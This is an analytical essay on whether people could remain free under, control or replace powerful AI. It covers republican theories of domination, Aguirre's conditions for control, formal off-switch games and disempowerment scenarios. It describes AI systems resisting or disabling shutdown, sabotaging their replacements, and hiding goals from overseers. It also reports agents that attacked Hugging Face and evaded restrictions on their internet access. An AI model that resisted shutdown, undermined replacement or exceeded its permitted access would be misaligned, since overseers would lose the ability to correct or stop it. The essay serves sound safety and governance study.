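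A government that listens to its citizens leaves them free only if they can also check it when its reasons fail to convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it. The same applies to an AI that asks people what they want and carries it out, like a civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, because AI can certainly be a useful tool. But people could not overthrow a superintelligence that was able to defeat any attempt to limit its power, so they would still depend on its kindness for it to listen.

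The hardest objection for Sparrow is that designers might build an AI that would never want to harm people or change its own motives. He admits that this strains republican ideas to their limits. He answers that people would still be at the machine's mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Their freedom would be safe only if the machine *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine limited in this way would be a genuine agent. He also fears that fixing its motives would lock in its mistakes about what people's interests are.

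His answer passes quickly over the cases between "never will" and "never could". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit allows that something inside an agent can reduce domination if it disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. If a master had a phobia so severe that he could not raise a whip, his servant would have less to fear than a servant whose master merely disliked whipping. An AI's built-in limits might disable it in the same way, but people would need to know that they did. They would also need to ask who had chosen the limits and could change them, since that person might be the master instead of the AI.

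Sparrow also applies Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. People could not meet a superintelligence as equals, and would have good reason to please it as dogs please their owners. He concludes that if AI research really might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider doing it at all. He allows that in some circumstances they should perhaps accept life as its pets, but thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

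### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains why it matters whether this is right. People board aircraft despite the risk of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended with everyone's release after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash. Similarly, if life as pets is the best that superintelligence can offer, and that life is bad, people can decide against building it without calculating the risks of anything worse (assuming that the alternatives aren't worse still).

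He sets out Sparrow's argument roughly like this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, because it could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck then puts God in place of the AI. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne infers that God is perfectly good. Sparrow's answers seem to apply here too. God's goodness would not give people control over him, and they couldn't overthrow him or look him in the eye as equals. God is also unable to want anything evil, yet few believers think this stops him from being an agent, which weakens Sparrow's doubt about a machine with built-in limits. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's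 argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, so people who hope he does have to reject one of its premises.

Luck suggests that people should want to be "optimally" free, which means as free as they can be while something could still stop them for the right reasons. He imagines that people use a friendly AI to make themselves rich and decadent, then decide to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. They succeed if the AI can't act against human interests, but an AI that can do so stops them. He considers the second outcome better, even though the AI dominates humanity. He compares this with Anca Gheaus's view that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more than freedom from domination.

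The story shows that freedom isn't the only thing worth wanting, but stopping an atrocity doesn't require an uncontrolled power. A court can stop a murderer, who can still appeal against its verdict. Luck's example needs an uncontrolled power only because all of humanity has gone wrong at once, so nobody else is left to stop it. Parents are also a doubtful comparison, since courts can remove a child from a cruel home and parents' power ends when the child grows up.

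The comparison with God does more to expose what Sparrow's argument assumes than to make a superintelligence attractive. Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make an AI good and might fail without noticing. Luck himself says that developing a friendly superintelligence may well be very bad, and he isn't particularly confident that it would be the right kind of agent to dominate people. He claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad.

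### Can anyone escape domination?

Critics object more generally that enough people acting together could overpower anyone, however strong. Keith Dowding called this the coalition problem in 2011. If a mere capacity to interfere is domination, everyone is already dominated by many potential coalitions, and a superintelligence would only add one more master. This objection would undermine the rest of republicanism as well as Sparrow's argument.

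The republican answer begins with organisation. The students in a lecture hall could throw their professor out if they all tried, but a student who rushed at the lectern would have no reason to expect the others to follow, so the professor needn't worry. By contrast, if a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant, any diner who tells him to leave can count on the staff and the other diners for support, and everyone there knows it. Lovett calls such a group a latent team, because it has already solved, or is about to solve, the problem of acting together.

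Pettit holds that an existing agent dominates a woman if it is possible *for* that agent to interfere with her now. If it is only possible *that* some group will form and gain power over her, she faces a risk rather than domination, and she should worry about it in proportion to how likely it is. Likewise, ten electric companies don't dominate a country merely because they could one day form a cartel.

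Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny press the objection further. Republicans want citizens to be able to check their government. But if the people together are strong enough to control the state, they must also be strong enough to overpower any one citizen, and there is no higher power to stop them. Pettit replies that citizens have ready-made plans only for certain things, such as voting, going to court and protesting. They resemble drivers, who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists.

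Kolodny answers that the people could stop checking the government and let it persecute a minority. Pettit says that they have no joint plan for stopping either. This is his least convincing reply, because people can stop without a joint plan. An unpopular minority may have good reason to fear a majority that would let the government persecute it, even if nobody has organised that majority.

Still, the main distinction is sound, and it makes freedom from domination a matter of degree that people can improve. It also means that anything that makes joint action easier can turn previously harmless people into a master. A single superintelligence that could act alone would not need to assemble a group, so the answer to Dowding does not undermine Sparrow's argument.

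### If freedom means non-interference

Someone who defines freedom as non-interference would judge most of these cases differently. The kind master's servant would be free as long as his master left him alone. The farmer would lose no freedom until the maker switched off her harvester or threatened to. A friendly superintelligence that rarely interfered might leave people freer than a democracy that passes many laws. Republicans can't entirely dismiss this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a community that regulates life down to the smallest detail, always by publicly known and non-arbitrary rules. Its members would have no master, but most people would hate to live there.

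The disagreement is narrower than it looks, though. If the servant has to flatter his master to be left alone, he has lost the option of speaking his mind *and* being left alone, and a defender of non-interference can count that as a loss of freedom. She can also care about how secure the servant is. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that his master will turn cruel, independently of other years. The chance that this will happen at some point in 50 years is

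$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39 \text{ percent}$$

so she has good reason to want the master's power reduced too.

The two views lead to different conclusions when the master is almost perfectly reliable. If the yearly chance were 0.01 percent, the chance over 50 years would be about half a percent. The servant might then accept the arrangement, especially if the alternative was poverty, but a republican would say that she still had a master.

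Before accepting a superintelligence on these terms, she would have to know that the chance was so small. For the risk over 50 years to stay below 1 percent, the yearly chance would have to be under about 0.02 percent. By the surgeons' rule of $3/n$, it would take a clean record of about 15,000 years to establish that, so she would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system worked.

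## A superintelligent system that could not be replaced

Someone who accepted a superintelligence because it seemed reliable might later find that she had been wrong and want to replace it. Power grids and pipelines are hard to replace because they are large, expensive and connected to so much else. A superintelligence might be hard to replace for the same reasons, and there would be other reasons that don't apply to grids or pipelines.

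### What superintelligence would add to ordinary infrastructure

A superintelligence would probably have aims, and it could pursue them by withholding its work until people gave it something, such as more computers or a promise to leave it running. The failure of the Spanish grid in April 2025 involved no such bargaining, because a power grid has no aims.

A superintelligent system could also anticipate attempts to replace it. When Germany looked for other sources of gas in 2022, the pipeline had no means of interfering. A superintelligence that expected people to replace it could sabotage the alternatives, as hackers say Newag's locks did. It could also become irreplaceable without breaking any rule, and with most people's gratitude, if it served everyone so well and so cheaply that its last competitor closed and no finance ministry would pay for a reserve.

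Finally, the system might do every job. A hospital that has a dispute with its power company can hire an electrician who doesn't work for the company. If a single system did the electrician's work, designed generators and advised the hospital on which one to buy, the hospital would need the system's help to replace it.

Programmers already know a small version of this problem. A compiler turns the code people write into a form a computer can run, and programmers use existing compilers to build new ones. Ken Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes a compiler he had altered in two ways. It added a secret password to the program that checks users' passwords, and it added both alterations to any new version of itself. Someone who read the new compiler's code would find nothing wrong, because the old compiler inserted the trick while building it. David Wheeler later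 showed how to detect the trick with a second compiler from another source. The second compiler can have faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. But if every compiler came from the same source, there would be no independent compiler to use for the test.

High intelligence alone would not give a system these features. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre distinguishes intelligence from autonomy (independence of action) and generality (breadth of skill). He thinks the combination of all three would allow machines to replace people wholesale. A program could be very intelligent, designing better drugs than any chemist, but do nothing else and leave people to decide which drugs to make. If it failed, chemists could return to their older methods, though they would make slower progress.

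### Aguirre's five conditions for control

Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, later argued that people could not control a system with all three. In *Control Inversion* (2025) he says that meaningful human control of a system requires five properties:

1. Comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing and why.
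2. Goal modification: they can change its goals.
3. Behavioural boundaries: they can set limits that it will keep to.
4. Decision override: they can reverse particular decisions.
5. Emergency shutdown: they can turn it off.

An airliner meets these conditions fairly well, although the crew can't shut it down until it lands. Aguirre gives three arguments that this level of control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable.

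His first argument is that control is inherently adversarial. People would be competing with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and he thinks they would lose no matter what constraints they had placed on it at the start. This is too strong, because a starting position can outweigh any amount of skill. The best chess program in the world can't beat a child if it has only a king and she has a king and a queen. To win, it would have to do something outside the rules of chess, such as talk her into resigning. A superintelligence might find ways around its constraints that people couldn't list in advance. That is a good reason to distrust any particular constraint, but it doesn't show that every constraint would fail. The argument also assumes that the system would resist control, which depends on how people had built it.

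The second argument is meant to hold even if the system's aims matched people's perfectly. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of her company's speed. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. In Clark's (2025) account of the analogy in *Import AI 435*, her staff mean well but can't keep waiting for her, so they find ways around her and gradually take over her decisions. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds this quite persuasive.

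The argument from speed is persuasive about day-to-day decisions, but less so about broad goals. A board of directors that meets on six days a year spends only about a fortieth as much time on the company as a full-time manager, yet boards still set broad aims and dismiss chief executives. They can do this because outside auditors check the accounts and other people could do the chief executive's job. People would likewise keep some control over the broadest goals of a much faster superintelligence if they had independent checks and a replacement. They would have neither if the superintelligence did the auditing and nothing else could do its job.

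Speed also leaves people less time to override a system. If they had ten days to stop a harmful plan carried out at human speed, they would have less than five hours to stop the same plan carried out 50 times faster. A plan that consisted of sending messages or moving money could speed up that much, but a construction project could not, because concrete would still take as long to set. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that people would have even more trouble overseeing many fast agents that interacted with one another, and that rolling a system back to an earlier state may be impossible after an irreversible action. For example, nobody can make a published secret private again.

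The gap in depth of thought that Aguirre describes is harder to address than the gap in speed. If people couldn't follow even a summary of a plan, they could still press the stop button, but they wouldn't know when to press it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it adequately. People could reject every plan they didn't understand, but the system would then do less for them. A cautious government might accept that loss, but it would worry about rivals that didn't.

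Aguirre's third argument concerns this rivalry. He argues that no one will build controls that could work in principle, because companies and countries are racing one another, they benefit from delegating to AI, and AI systems might spread beyond anyone's reach. This depends on what people choose to do, and they could choose differently. Aguirre seems to agree. In the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human, he proposes legal limits on the computing power used for AI, and thinks governments could enforce them because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He also concedes in *Control Inversion* that superintelligence might be controllable by technical means. Developers would have to prove mathematically that each system stayed within its limits and expand its abilities gradually, which would almost completely reverse their current priorities.

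His arguments therefore support a narrower conclusion than "unattainable". If developers continue as they are, people will probably first lose the ability to override individual decisions. They will also lose control of the broad goals if they have no independent way to check the system and nothing to replace it with.

### The off-switch game

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. A machine with a fixed goal would have a reason to prevent this, even if it did not care about its own survival, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In laboratory tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

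Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a machine could have a reason to leave its switch alone. Their machine wants whatever is best for a particular person, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her is $U$, and it can do one of three things:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the switch.
2. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.
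3. It can tell her what it plans and wait, so that she can either allow the action or switch the machine off.

Suppose that she knows what she wants and never makes a mistake. She will allow the action if $U$ is positive and press the switch if it is negative. By waiting instead of deciding for itself, the machine gains

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

where $E$ means the average over everything the machine considers possible. For example, suppose it thinks that $U$ is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If it acts at once, it expects $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$. If it waits, she will stop the bad action and allow the good one, so it expects $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The gain from waiting is 2. The machine therefore has a reason to keep its switch working even though it is 90 percent sure that its plan is good. If it were certain that $U$ was +10, it would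 expect 10 either way, and the gain would be 0.

People do make mistakes, however. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting is then worth

$$(1-e) \times 9 - e \times 2 = 9 - 11e$$

which is more than 7 only if $e$ is below about 18 percent. If the machine thought the chance of a bad outcome was 1 percent instead of 10, it would bypass anyone who erred more than about 2 percent of the time. A machine that was certain would bypass anyone who might err at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer him a big red off switch.

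Their own model of error treats people as more reliable, because it assumes that they err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops that assumption and works out what the machine will do for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person can err, a machine will keep its switch only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty may not be enough. With the original numbers and an error rate of 25 percent, waiting is worth only 6.25, so the uncertain machine would still act at once.

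A superintelligent machine would presumably be harder to keep uncertain about what people want, because it could learn this by reading what they write and watching what they do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a machine with other sources of the same information might prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. It would defer to the person with the switch only while it had no better source.

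A superintelligence would also know a great deal that people didn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that this can matter even if the person never reasons badly. In their example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for her:

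| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, she should refuse on version 1, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2, where it is +2. Her average over all four cases is then $(0 + 0 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1$. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, her average is $(3 + 0 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. She does better when the assistant sometimes bypasses her, because old code can do little harm, while new code can crash her computer.

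If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every choice correctly and get an average of 2. So a machine that can explain what it knows can safely leave the decision to a rational person, which shows how much Aguirre's fourth property depends on his first. But a superintelligence might know far more than it could explain. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that knows everything the person knows never has to defer to her. They also found that obvious remedies can backfire, because in some cases the best strategy has the machine defer less after the person learns more or after the two gain a limited way to communicate.

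*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an approach that does not rely on uncertainty. The machine ranks its goals, and a lower goal counts only when the higher ones are tied. Keeping people's access to the off switch ranks above the task, so no amount of success at the task could justify disabling the switch. The paper proves that such a machine would accept correction in a single decision. For machines that act over many steps and create further agents, it proves only that the probability of a violation stays below a limit. Engineers would also need to give a real system exactly these goals, and nobody can yet do that reliably with systems that learn from examples. The paper also shows that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, since a machine could obey its switch but do harm until someone pressed it, or do a great deal of good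 but ignore the switch.

*The Veto Variable* concludes that no result settles whether training would push a real system toward accepting correction or resisting it. It mentions the researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a machine that roughly accepted correction would tend to correct its own remaining faults. It also cites Joe Carlsmith's study of the opposite fear, that training would produce machines that hid their goals to protect them, which left the matter open.

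All these models assume that somebody is willing to press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give switching off a value of 0 by convention, since $U$ measures how much better or worse the action is than switching off. Dependence on a machine can make switching it off worse than allowing a bad action. Suppose the machine in the first example also runs the hospitals, and switching it off would mean a loss of 30. A rational person would then allow the bad action even though the switch works, because losing 20 is better than losing 30. The machine could predict this, so it would gain nothing by waiting for her decision and have no reason to disable the switch. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but lack an acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

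### From AI's power to human disempowerment

If people did lose control of powerful AI systems, it would remain to be shown what else they would lose. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment:

- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

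Suppose AI systems left the Earth to humans and built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might live as well as ever, and nobody would order them about, but they would have a say in almost nothing that civilisation did. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement, though he admits that some would deny it was disempowerment.

As Bales's example of the cancer cure showed, one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing by it, so an AI system's wealth and technology would not by themselves disempower people. Bales considers two ways they could still lead to disempowerment. First, an AI system might use them to get power over people, either to make them work for it or to stop them from interfering. The system would have to be in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that it had little to gain from their work and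 little to fear from their anger. AI might pass through this range as it improves. Or the range might not exist, because any system able to overpower humanity might be so capable that it had no reason to do so.

Second, AI systems could take resources that people need. This could happen at any high level of capability, since a system whose goals require land could take it regardless of what the farmers on it can do. The amount taken would depend on the system's goals. Bales contrasts a system that has to recommend within a minute whether to make one stock trade with a system that tries to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means. The first would need very few resources, while the second could always use more and might treat even slight human interference as a threat.

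Bales mentions that a system above the middle range might leave people alone. That would be much less comforting to people who already depended on it. If a superintelligence ran the farms, hospitals and power stations and then lost interest in them, it could incapacitate millions of people without taking anything from them or giving them orders. They would be worse off than if they had never used it, because they would have lost their older ways of doing the work.

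Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment. He lists ten claims, not all of which have to be true, that bear on how likely such disempowerment is. They include the claims that some systems will have goals of unlimited scope, that people won't be able to shape those goals well enough, and that force will serve AI systems better than cooperation. He thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if the assumptions of writers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky hold, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

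That seems a fair judgement about AI systems seizing power, which is all Bales set out to assess. But one of his ten claims is that people will voluntarily hand a lot of power to AI systems, and this is much less speculative than the others because it requires only that people keep delegating. Handing over power voluntarily is also the main driver of the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which can happen without any system seizing power.

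### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that people will delegate in that way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject the view that AI is a separate agent on its way to superintelligence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, but over decades and under human direction.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in part, that people adopt technology much more slowly than engineers invent it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. They expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. These delays would give institutions time to adapt.

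They also think that talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power. People became powerful by using tools and will keep using them, so the right comparison is between an AI system and people equipped with AI. An organisation will usually try a system on less important jobs before giving it an important one, and a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at those earlier jobs. More and more human work would then consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. Organisations could use audits, automatic monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access.

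If they are right, AI will stay replaceable for the same reasons that other infrastructure does. A hospital will adopt it one task at a time and keep the old method until the new one has been shown to work. Their prediction of slow adoption seems sound for hospitals and courts. It is less reassuring for systems that can recognise a test, because good behaviour in minor jobs might then be weak evidence of how they would behave in major ones.

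An AI system can also do harm before anyone has adopted it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had trusted those agents with an important job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that people then contained the agents and learned from the attack, as they do after other industrial accidents, though this reply depends on the first accidents being small enough to learn from.

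### Competition, trade and consent

Aguirre's argument is strongest if there is only one superintelligence. There might instead be many AI systems with different makers and aims. Bales points out that people could then ally with some systems against others, so any system that used force would be taking a serious risk. Each system would also be replaceable, and some could check the work of others, as Wheeler's second compiler checks the first.

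How much it helps to have several systems depends on how independent they are. If their makers trained them on the same text with similar methods, they might share blind spots, much as separate teams of programmers make the same mistakes. The systems might also find it easier to make deals with one another than with people. Even with ten systems to choose from, people could still depend on AI as a whole.

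Even a single powerful system might prefer trade to force. War is expensive even for the winner, and a country often does better by buying its neighbour's goods than by invading. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that AI with goals of its own would be quite unlikely to subjugate or wipe out humanity, and more probably would cooperate with people or avoid them. Bales thinks AI systems might have reasons to trade peacefully similar to those countries have, but adds that critics accuse powerful countries of using trade to gain power over weaker ones, as Hirschman argued Germany did with Bulgaria.

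Trade also protects the weaker side only while that side has something worth buying. Economists often observe that a lawyer who types faster than her secretary should still employ him, because typing would take time away from her legal work. But if she could make a copy of herself for less than the cost of the secretary's food, she would let him go. Software is easy to copy, so AI systems might be in that position once there were enough chips and electricity, though people would have something to sell until then.

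People could also hand over power deliberately, on terms that let them take it back. They would then be like Bales's basketball players, who consent to the coach's decisions and can leave the team. Keep the Future Human's summary allows that humanity might one day choose to build systems that were less like tools and more like wise benefactors, and says that humanity as a whole should make that decision. It also calls the decision irreversible. In that case, only people alive at the time would have consented, and their grandchildren would live under an arrangement they had never accepted and couldn't end.

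A revocable handover would avoid this, but a treaty clause wouldn't be enough to guarantee one. The Romans appointed dictators in emergencies for no more than six months, and for centuries the dictators gave the power back. Julius Caesar, who had an army and didn't want to give up power, became dictator for life. A handover to AI would stay revocable only if the system couldn't or wouldn't stop people from taking power back, and if people could still run things adequately without it. People could test the second condition by handing over one function at a time and regularly taking it back for a while. The first could be tested only in part, since a system that intended to keep its power might cooperate with every test.

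### Replacing today's models

The AI models of 2026 are still easy to replace one at a time. On the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead on 7 September 2026. By 29 September, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with a score of 58. A customer who insisted on the best model would have had to switch within about three weeks, but several other models were nearly as good.

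Customers can also use open models, which anyone can download and run. These are behind the leading models, but not hopelessly far behind. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its best open model that September. Clark reports that Stanford University and the company Together AI tested open models on about a million chat and reasoning questions. Models that could run on a user's own computer answered 88.7 percent of them accurately, up from 48.7 percent in 2024 and about 23 percent in 2023. The study covered only single questions and answers, so it doesn't show that an open model could take over a job that lasts for days. But a user whose supplier cut her off would lose little when asking everyday questions.

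The companies have also shown that they can stop their own models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because an agent had evaded restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says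 the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

These were real overrides, and they were expensive for companies in a race, so they count against the view that competition always defeats caution. But they were voluntary, and each company stopped only its own work. They were also bearable for the same reason as the grounding of the 737 MAX. Few customers depended on a model still in training, nobody depended on one that was never released, and people who needed AI in the meantime could use a competitor's model.

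Giving up AI as a whole would require every company and government to stop together, including those that hoped to gain by continuing while others stopped. Nobody has the authority to order this. Governments could restrict the supply of new chips, as Aguirre proposes, but that would not turn off the chips already in use. Nor could anyone recall the open models, because people have copied them onto their own computers. Open models therefore make AI as a whole harder to switch off, even though they protect customers against any one supplier.

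When one model stops, its users can switch to the next best and lose only the difference between the two. If every model stopped, they would lose the difference between AI and whatever they could still do without it. In 2026 that loss would probably be painful but bearable for most organisations, since they had managed without language models five years earlier and still employed people who remembered how. The loss will grow as those people retire and as companies design new work around AI. A company could measure its own part of the loss by working without AI for a day every few months, but this would not show what would happen if its suppliers, its bank and the local hospital lost AI at the same time.
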